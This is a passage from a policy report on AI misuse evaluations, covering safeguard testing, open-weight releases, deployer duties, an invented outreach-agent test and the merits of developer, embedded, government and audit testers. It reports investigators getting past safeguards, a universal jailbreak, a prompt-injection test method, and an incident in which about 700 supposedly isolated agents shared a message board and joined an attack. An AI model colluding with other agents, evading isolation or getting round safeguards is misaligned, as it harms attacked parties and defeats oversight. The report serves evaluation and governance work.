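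The investigators randomly assigned each of the four services to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. All four produced information that could help carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked this information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

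The test covered planning for physical attacks, so it doesn't show how well the same services would block a cyberattack or a propaganda campaign. It also took place before GPT-6 Astra was released. GAO didn't disclose which service produced which result, and the services faced different tasks, so readers can't rank the companies. GAO also didn't measure how much more the services would help an attacker than a search engine would.

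The result still gives developers serious reason to reconsider how they measure success. A safeguard passes a refusal test if it refuses a request, or even suspends the account, but it has still failed if the user obtains the information later the same day. Evaluators should therefore give some testers a harmful goal, an ordinary customer's access and a fixed amount of time, and record whether they achieve the goal in simulation.

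### Open-weight models

Under OpenAI's framework, developers can defend the release of a dangerous but closed model by showing that it refuses harmful requests, that monitoring catches abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. None of these safeguards works reliably once anyone can download the model, because users can train away the refusals and run the model unmonitored, and the developer can't revoke their access.

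A release decision for an open-weight model therefore has to rest on capability. The evaluator should test the model with its refusals removed and with further training for the task, since an attacker could make both changes. OpenAI includes this kind of training in its tests when it plans to release a model's weights. Such training matters for propaganda too, since extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. The developer should also allow a wider margin for error, because it can't withdraw a model after people have copied it.

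The extra risk of releasing an open model depends on what is already available. If attackers can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one protects few people. Open models also help defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who were analysing an attack when commercial filters blocked them. These arguments support releasing a model that matches existing open ones, but they are weak if it would be the first open model with Astra's capabilities.

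Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If he is right, the restrictions on Astra will have given defenders several months to a little over a year. That is enough time for companies to repair many flaws, if they use it. The NCSC has advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, stop using outdated ones and rehearse their response to an attack, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

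An open model of that strength could also weaken the rules for closed ones. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and the lack of protection rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which is easy when the other model is open and has no enforceable safeguards.

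## Whether deployers should have to run these evaluations

OpenAI's safeguard tests cover its models and the products it sells itself. Many people use those models through another company's product, which adds that company's data and tools. Shavit and colleagues thought it might be important to require such companies to run misuse evaluations too, but left open which ones.

### The case for a duty

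A deployer chooses the agent's tools, data and users, and each choice can create a misuse risk that the model alone did not pose. A model that writes persuasive letters is more useful to a propagandist once a product adds 50,000 names, notes on each person and an email account that spam filters don't block. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators, because an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies also affect how safely it behaves.

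Connecting a model to tools may also make it less likely to refuse. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) cites research in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they ran on. If that holds for a particular product, it will refuse less often than the model did when the developer tested it in a chat window, and only a test of the product would reveal this.

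Another argument for requiring deployers to test concerns incentives. Shavit and colleagues say that accountability should encourage people to reduce harm as efficiently as possible. A deployer can delete a sensitive column from its database in minutes, which the developer can't do. But testing costs money, and a firm that skips it can charge less. Shavit and colleagues expect competition to put similar pressure on monitoring. Requiring every competitor to test would remove the advantage of skipping it.

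### The objections

The most obvious objections to requiring deployers to run these evaluations are cost and expertise. These rule out requiring every deployer to measure a model's full capability, because few could afford the tests or contain them safely. They are much weaker objections to requiring a deployer to test its own product with the safeguards on, which may take a few weeks of staff time.

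Deployers also rarely have access to a model without safeguards, so they often can't tell a refusal from a lack of ability. That matters less in a product test, which is meant to show what customers could do with the safeguards in place. But the result can go out of date as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak or the developer updates the model, so the deployer has to repeat the test.

If every deployer tested the underlying model, they would repeat much of the same work. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which they note could simplify evaluation. Developers can test those models once for everyone, but each product needs its own tests because two firms may connect the same model to very different data. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from several providers, so their deployers would have to repeat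 product tests for each model they offer.

Inexperienced staff could cause harm when they run these tests, since someone who tries out a deceptive email on a live system may send it to a real customer. A deployer that can't set up a closed test environment shouldn't run the tests.

The test methods may also be too immature for the law to rely on. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The paper warns that the results of agent security evaluations can change with minor differences in wording and only partly reflect real deployment. A law requiring products to reach a certain score would therefore be premature. It would be easier to defend requiring deployers to run a test, keep the records and explain how they responded to the results.

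Finally, a malicious user who can't misuse one product may buy access to the model and connect his own tools, in which case the deployer's test would prevent little harm. This objection is convincing for a product that adds only an interface. It is less convincing for one that supplies personal data or an established way of reaching people, because propagandists often struggle to find an audience. The objection is therefore a better reason to limit which products a duty covers than to reject the duty.

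### What deployers disclose now

The AI Agent Index, released in February 2026, is the best available evidence about what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues chose its 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with limited oversight, pursue a complex goal, change something outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be public, general-purpose and ready to use without programming skills. Either the product had to attract a lot of interest, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or be prominent in AI. The index covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms as they stood on 31 December 2025.

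The researchers found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They found documented outside tests for three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. They do not explain how they classified the other four. One of these may be HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform. A security firm tested it for weaknesses, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

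Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though a case study in the same paper gives the number as two. All four came from companies that train their own models, as did the three agents with documented outside tests. The researchers found neither an agent-specific system card nor documented outside tests for any indexed product built on someone else's model.

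These companies may have tested their agents and kept the results private to protect customers or avoid embarrassment. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and corrections from the companies, and they recorded "none found" separately from a confirmed "none". They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments.

Suppose half of all deployers test their agents, and 30% of those that test publish the results. Among the deployers that publish nothing, 41% would still have run tests (0.35/0.85). Publishing nothing would therefore be weak evidence that a company hadn't run tests, lowering the estimated chance that it had from 50% to 41%.

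The index is also a poor guide to misuse testing, because its safety category covers many other subjects, such as sandboxing and protection against hostile websites. It excludes products made for a single field, and its criteria favour large companies, so it can't show whether the maker of a small scheduling assistant discloses even less.

Most companies don't disclose what testing they did, if any, so customers and regulators can't check it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their findings support a duty to disclose tests more directly than a duty to run them. A buyer would learn more even from a statement that a company ran no misuse evaluation than from most current product pages.

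### Attacks on an agent and misuse by its user

Shavit and colleagues call it a vulnerability when an attacker can take over or undermine an agent, and abuse when someone uses the agent for harm. A company that has tested only for vulnerabilities may wrongly believe that it has also tested for abuse.

An evaluator might test an agent's vulnerability to prompt injection by hiding instructions in a web page, having an honest user ask the agent to summarise the page, and checking whether the agent follows the hidden instructions. The evaluator tests for misuse by playing a dishonest user who asks for something harmful, and checking whether the agent does it. An agent that always obeyed its user and ignored everyone else would do perfectly on the vulnerability test but could fail every misuse test.

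The protections differ too. A filter that removes hidden instructions from web pages doesn't stop a harmful request from the user. Asking the user to approve each email protects an honest user from the agent's mistakes, but a dishonest one will click "approve", so someone else has to review the action. Limiting what data the agent can use and what it can send can reduce both risks.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which an organisation gives an agent broad permission to install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority to delete them. Checking the insider's permissions would prevent this, but a similar check wouldn't stop a customer who is allowed to send marketing emails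 from using that permission to send propaganda.

### What the guidance recommends

The six agencies advise developers and vendors to evaluate agents against relevant threat models, use elicitation techniques, and have testers look for loopholes in a sandbox. Operators may want to consult this advice when choosing an agent. A separate list for vendors and operators includes threat modelling, a gradual rollout, minimal permissions, limits on resource use and human approval for high-impact actions.

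The agencies do recommend that operators regularly assess an agent's security once it is running, including by having testers attack it. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Most of the advice concerns agents that outsiders compromise or that behave unexpectedly, so an operator could follow nearly all of it without considering what a dishonest customer might do.

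Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, addresses deployers more directly. It is for organisations that build agents themselves or buy them from others. Under the framework, they should judge risk by the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, the range of its actions and whether those actions can be reversed. One of its examples of a hard-to-reverse action is emailing people outside the organisation. The framework also recommends testing before deployment whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly.

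IMDA lists five types of harm: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that this list focuses on the consequences of malfunction. MDDI's launch statement for the framework's first version, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also gives unauthorised and erroneous actions as examples of new risks. A propaganda email that the user requested and the agent sent correctly doesn't fit easily under any of the five headings. But IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, includes attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. A deployer could also test for misuse this way by adding tasks that a malicious customer might set.

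The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which Khoo and colleagues developed at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, is more detailed. An organisation lists what its agent can do, such as searching the web, running code or sending official messages. It then looks up the associated risks, scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and applies controls to those above a threshold it has chosen. The digital ministry and the cybersecurity agency gave feedback on the framework, according to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* page.

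The amount of work depends on the product. In one worked example, a hypothetical research assistant had 38 possible risks, 10 of which needed controls. In another, an agent that built and deployed web applications had 48, 25 of which needed controls. Some of the difference came from a stricter threshold in the second example. Khoo and colleagues have not yet tested whether the framework reduces harm.

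The framework states that agents may facilitate fraud and scams, but its method makes misuse easy to overlook. Every risk in its register must come from one of three failures: the agent doesn't work as intended, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. None of these occurs when an authorised user asks for something harmful and gets it. For official messages, the draft register lists misleading recipients about who wrote a message and making inaccurate promises. Adding "an authorised user pursues a harmful goal" as a fourth failure would cover misuse without changing the rest of the method.

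None of these documents is binding, unlike the EU's duties on deployers and on firms that modify models, or the US state laws on frontier AI.

### Ways to share the work

Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers could run evaluations on deployers' behalf. Developers have the staff, access to the model and often a contained environment for testing. They can't examine every product, but they could test common combinations of tools. Twenty of the 30 indexed agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, which should make these combinations easier to reproduce. A developer could, for example, publish results for its model with web search, email and a fictional contact database. A deployer with a similar product would then have to test only its own data, instructions and limits. Because the developer earns money from the deployer's use of the model,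 an outsider should be able to inspect the results.

Alternatively, the duty to test could depend on what the agent can reach. Sensitive data and outside contact are good criteria, and IMDA already treats both as risk factors. An agent that summarises internal meetings could be exempt, while one that can contact strangers using personal data, or run code against outside systems, would need a test.

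Deployers shouldn't use a risk ranking designed for mistakes to decide whether to run these evaluations. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether human review was practical. Dayos put password resets in the lowest tier, which the agent handles without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. This is reasonable for honest users, because anyone can reset a password again, but an intruder may need a password for only a few minutes. Dayos may have identity checks that aren't in the case study, but the three criteria don't cover what a dishonest requester would gain.

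Developers can also share their test results with deployers. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use of the agents on its platform, and its business customers can't inspect the underlying model's behaviour. A useful report would include the model version, the tools and safeguards used in the test, and the types of misuse that succeeded. It should also mention gaps in monitoring, such as the one in OpenAI's programming interface for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can describe such gaps without sharing working jailbreaks.

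Testing by developers and testing by deployers complement each other. The strongest case is for a narrow duty that applies only to deployers whose agents can contact outsiders or act on outsiders' systems. It would require them to test the finished product with its safeguards on and keep a record that a regulator can inspect. Developers should test for dangerous capabilities and give deployers enough information to interpret their own results.

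### An illustrative test of an outreach agent

All the numbers in this illustration are invented. A firm sells an outreach agent to charities, shops and campaign groups. The agent runs on another company's model and can search a contact database, look people up on the web and send email. The database contains ages, postcodes, past donations and notes from earlier conversations.

The firm writes 40 misuse tasks, ten in each of four groups. Staff run each task five times on the model alone and five times on the product, which makes 400 runs. They use the same model version, settings and token limit for both, and leave the safeguards on. All recipients are fictitious, email goes to a closed server, and web searches return saved pages about invented people.

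The model alone can't send email, so a fair comparison has to allow for what its user could do by hand. The tester may paste records into the conversation and copy text out of it. A run counts as a success if the tester reaches the harmful goal with no more than ten minutes of manual work.

| Misuse tasks | Successes, model alone | Successes, product | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting deceptive political messages to each recipient | 18 of 50 | 30 of 50 | Check users and report to the developer |
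| Writing emails meant to obtain passwords | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 | Report to the developer |
| Choosing recipients by a sensitive trait | 5 of 50 | 31 of 50 | Remove data fields |
| Contacting thousands of people | 2 of 50 | 27 of 50 | Limit sending |
| All tasks | 28 of 200 (14%) | 92 of 200 (46%) | |

The difference of 32 percentage points is the firm's estimate of what the whole product adds, including the database, tools, standing instructions and any filters. A difference like this could be negative if the firm's filters blocked requests that the model would have fulfilled.

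The five runs of each task resemble each other, so the firm shouldn't treat the 400 runs as independent. It should calculate the difference for each of the 40 tasks and measure how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation is 40 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about 19 to 45 points. For the ten political tasks alone, with the same variation, the interval runs from about −5 to +53, so the product may add nothing to political misuse. The firm should still respond to its 60% success rate.

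The largest increase is in choosing recipients by a sensitive trait. To find the cause, the firm hides the notes and donation history from the agent and repeats those ten tasks five times each. If successes fall from 31 to 8, the firm should withhold those fields unless a customer has a good reason to use them. If successes barely change, the agent is probably inferring the trait from something else, such as postcodes or web searches.

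The product also makes it much easier to contact thousands of people. If honest customers rarely write to more than 200 new people a day, the firm can set a daily limit of 200. A campaign aimed at 5,000 people would then take 25 days instead of one, which gives staff time to notice complaints. If the limit applied to each account, someone with ten accounts could still finish in two and a half days, so it should apply to each verified customer.

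A campaign group with a legitimate reason to send tailored political messages and an impostor could send almost identical text, so no filter that reads only the text can reliably tell them apart. Before enabling political messages or large mailings, the deployer should verify who the customer is and whether it controls the email address it claims. Staff can repeat the evaluation tasks from an unverified account to confirm that the check works.

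The password tasks succeeded almost as often on the model alone as in the product, so the weakness is probably in the model or its safeguards. The firm should promptly and privately send the developer the successful password transcripts, along with the 18 successful political ones from the model alone, since other products may have the same problem. If the model refused a request when tested alone but agreed to it inside the product, the firm should also check whether its own instructions weakened the refusal.

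The firm should decide before the test which results require action. For example, it might change the product whenever the product adds at least 20 points in any group, and report every successful password task. After each change, staff should repeat the affected misuse tasks and run ordinary ones, such as thanking a donor, to check whether the change harms honest customers. If no change lowers the risk enough, the firm should remove the feature or postpone the launch.

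Reading 400 transcripts at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. Most firms that can build such a product could spare that time, though writing good tasks and setting up the closed environment would take longer.

The test doesn't measure whether the messages would persuade anyone. It also compares the agent with the model alone, but ordinary mailing software already lets a person with a list write to thousands of people. To estimate the full uplift, the firm would have to compare its agent with a user who has both the model and that software.

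### Dividing the tests

Whoever controls a part of the system should usually test that part, unless the test needs access or containment they lack. Under this rule, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for some of the developer's tests, because further training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

| Test | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Full cyberattack capability, safeguards off | Runs it or hires a specialist | Reads the results |
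| Persuasion trials with people | Runs them for the model | Helps if the product uses unusually rich personal data |
| Influence campaigns on simulated platforms | Runs them with common tools | Says which posting tools and account limits the product has |
| Refusals and jailbreaks | Tests the model through every interface it offers | Reports failures, and repeats the tests after fine-tuning |
| Misuse through the product's own data and tools | Supplies sample tasks, and runs the test for deployers that can't | Runs it with safeguards on |
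| Sending limits, user checks and product monitoring | Advises on known patterns of abuse | Tests them from honest, dishonest and stolen accounts |
| Harmful work split into innocent-looking pieces | Tests detection across products and accounts | Tests detection across accounts in its own product |
| Prompt injection and other attacks on the agent | Tests the model's resistance | Tests the product with its own websites, documents and inboxes |
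| Changes after launch | Repeats model tests and notifies deployers | Repeats product tests when the model, data or tools change |

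## Developers, hired evaluators and government institutes as testers

To test a model's full capability for cyberattacks or influence campaigns, evaluators need a version without safeguards and a secure place to run it. The developer has both, but it also wants to sell the model, so customers and governments have reason to want independent tests as well. Outsiders can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them.

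Five kinds of tester could do the work, and two of them are fairly new. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with some of an employee's access. A licensed auditor would hold a government licence to check developers against set criteria.

| Tester | Access without safeguards | Expertise | Independence | Security | Time before release | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
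| Developer's own team | Complete | Knows the model best, but can't cover every field | Weak | Keeps the model in-house | Months, starting in training | The company decides |
| Hired or nonprofit evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | Often deep in one field | Needs the developer for access and sometimes income | Varies widely | Sometimes only days | Limited by contract |
| Embedded evaluator | Potentially close to an employee's | Deep, but very few people | Depends on who pays and who can end the arrangement | Works on the company's systems | Can start in training | From needing approval to facing no veto |
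| Government institute | Often, by voluntary agreement | Can add classified knowledge | Has nothing to sell, but answers to politicians | Can use classified facilities | Depends on developers and other governments | Officials can stop it |
| Licensed auditor | Whatever the law requires | Still to be built up | Strong only if the developer doesn't choose the auditor | The licence could set a standard | Could be continuous | The law could require it |

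### The developer's own team

Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* reports that in 2024 Newton Cheng of Anthropic launched a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to hack a simulated target. Few outsiders could run a test on that scale. Developers can also test a model while still training it and act on what they find, as OpenAI did when it restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra a month before release.

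Early access matters more as models become able to cause harm before anyone outside the company uses them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, which supports his argument.

In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that no single organisation can easily hire world-class specialists in every relevant subject. It had worked with outside biosecurity experts on a trial of GPT-4, and noted that involving experts in grading helps to show that a test is objective.

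The more serious problem is the developer's interest in the result. Hobbhahn told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that companies without hard constraints can easily talk themselves into cutting tests short to stay in the race. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that at a workshop that year, Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised companies for writing their own tests and grading themselves. Even without falsifying a score, a team under pressure can affect the result by choosing a smaller token budget or reading an ambiguous threshold generously, and can defend each decision on its own.

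OpenAI's decision to declare Astra Critical is evidence on the other side, because it restricted the company's own product. But outsiders see only what companies publish, so they can't tell how often developers decide the other way. Some companies publish almost nothing. ASPI (2026), an Australian research institute, cites a SemiAnalysis review of 857 model releases by nine leading Chinese laboratories. The laboratories had published a safety-evaluation result for 31 of those releases, and only nine of the results were available by the day of release.

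### Hired and nonprofit evaluators

Some of Irregular's customers are developers. METR's website says it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although developers give it free access and tokens. METR still depends on developers because it needs their permission. Of the 22 assessments on its list, 19 were partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that anyone can download.

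In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Some testers told Axios they now get days to study a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

These limits can rule out the most informative tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range lasted 42.6 hours. At that pace, an evaluator running only one copy at a time would finish one run in a three-day window and need almost 18 days for ten.

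Good tests also cost more than many evaluators can afford. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder cyber benchmark based on serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market, where governments also bid. At those prices, a set of 20, the number in OpenAI's recent Chrome test, would cost $1 million to $2 million.

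The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented example of how dependence affects an evaluator's work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

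The investigation was planned to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the report might have contained that mistake.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement. Citing intellectual property, it limited the investigators to 30 quotations from the agents' private reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note this in the report.

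METR needs good relationships with developers, and the investigators also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible than one that claimed complete independence. It also shows that a ban on payment won't remove the pressure on an evaluator who hopes to be invited back.

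Evaluators also need the developer's employees to speak freely. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way the remaining staff may become more cautious.

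Researchers without a contract are freer to choose their questions, but they can test only what the public can use. Participants in the 2024 workshop called for "safe harbors", legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. These protections would help academics examine released products but wouldn't give them access to a model with its safeguards removed.

### Evaluators inside the company

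On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

The negotiations went less smoothly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

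By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying it can't veto METR's publications but can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The six employees can't share their work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

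OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The arrangements at the two companies differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Subject | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
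| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model tests and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers only that training run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
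| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Of these seven, only METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei and Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but points out that they are short pilots and that none involves checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

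Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine also has a conflict of interest, but its account of the restrictions largely agrees with Apollo's announcement.

The concern about Faculty is different, because Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, because a critical report could endanger far more revenue than the evaluator earns for writing it. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funds should eventually pay for evaluations.

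A small team inside a large company will also miss things. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, comparing them with the rotating teams that examine large banks. But even one person can find serious problems. Earlier in 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, though it is unclear how many others the employee missed.

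For misuse testing, the topics evaluators are assigned matter as much as the access they get. OpenAI's first four assessments concentrate on alignment and on how it controls models during training and internal use. SecureBio covers biology and chemistry. Faculty's work on safeguards may include cyber misuse, but none of the announced assignments measures how well a model could run a propaganda campaign.

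### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need to win customers, and it can build tests around what intelligence services know about real attackers. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and that new agreements allowed testing in classified environments. AISI had similar access and developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which exposed a weakness that remained after OpenAI's own testing.

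These institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers, which leaves them exposed to pressure from other governments. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

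Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, so any such policy hadn't always prevented the institute from testing models before release.

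On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed its request. The reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment when Reuters asked. But the next day Narayan said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

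The interruption was short, but AISI missed the chance to warn Anthropic before Mythos 5.1 launched, though it can still study the model later. METR, an American organisation, published an assessment of Opus 5.5 on the day that model came out. Having testers in different countries makes it less likely that one political decision will leave a model without any outside scrutiny.

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who wanted security agencies to have more influence over testing. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role, which suggests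 at least one developer valued a civilian tester.

CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, so the halt wasn't permanent or complete. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, so the report is weak evidence that CAISI was again free to publish criticism of unreleased American models.

Some secrecy is justified. A report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, and details of classified tests may reveal what intelligence services know. A government can keep those details secret and still publish the model version, the test conditions and the overall result. If it publishes nothing, people outside government can't tell whether a test found no danger, found a serious one or never took place.

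### Proposals for independent audit

Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a more regular system of audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Independent experts would have deep and timely access to examine a developer's whole organisation as well as its models, and would update their assessment as risks change. A scale of AI Assurance Levels would show how much confidence an audit justifies.

An auditor could add something without repeating every test, by checking that a developer used the token budget it claims, counted refusals correctly and reported the runs that went badly. If a developer has misreported 5% of its runs, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported run (1−0.95⁶⁰). This works only if the auditor draws the sample from the complete logs. The first transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation had gaps, which shows that records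 can be incomplete even when a company is cooperating.

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. A federal bill and new California laws have taken up the idea. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep clients.

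A licence wouldn't prevent this by itself. If developers can choose among licensed auditors, they can favour a lenient one, which gives the others a reason to be lenient too. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor, and some alternatives. One remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the auditors, so that an auditor wouldn't lose its next contract over an unwelcome finding.

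The cost of testing is a weak objection for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, while METR, an evaluator, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The objection is much stronger for small developers, so the duty should depend on a model's capability rather than apply to every firm that trains one.

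Companies also worry that auditors will carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would worsen the shortage of skilled people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so separate six-person teams at five developers would take up at least 60% of them. Keeping teams apart within an organisation, as METR does at Anthropic, protects secrets while leaving the rest of the organisation free to do other work, but the organisation still needs enough people to staff each team.

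The shortage may ease as funding increases. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. But training people to build a cyber range or recognise sandbagging will take longer than hiring them, and auditors without these skills may give false reassurance. Lawmakers could first require audits of records and test conditions, which need fewer specialists, then add independent capability tests as the field grows.

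### Who tests for propaganda

There is much less independent testing for propaganda than for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests whether its models can run whole propaganda campaigns, and Google DeepMind has tested for manipulation, but both companies were testing their own models. OpenAI's examples of outside assessments of GPT-5 cover autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, but not political persuasion. METR concentrates on autonomous capabilities and AI research, and Irregular on security.

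AISI is the main exception, since its researchers took part in the large persuasion trials led by Hackenburg, but these were research studies, and no release depended on them. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said AISI would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. The announcement listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of AISI's concerns. It gave AISI little reason to prioritise work on propaganda, though it didn't rule it out.

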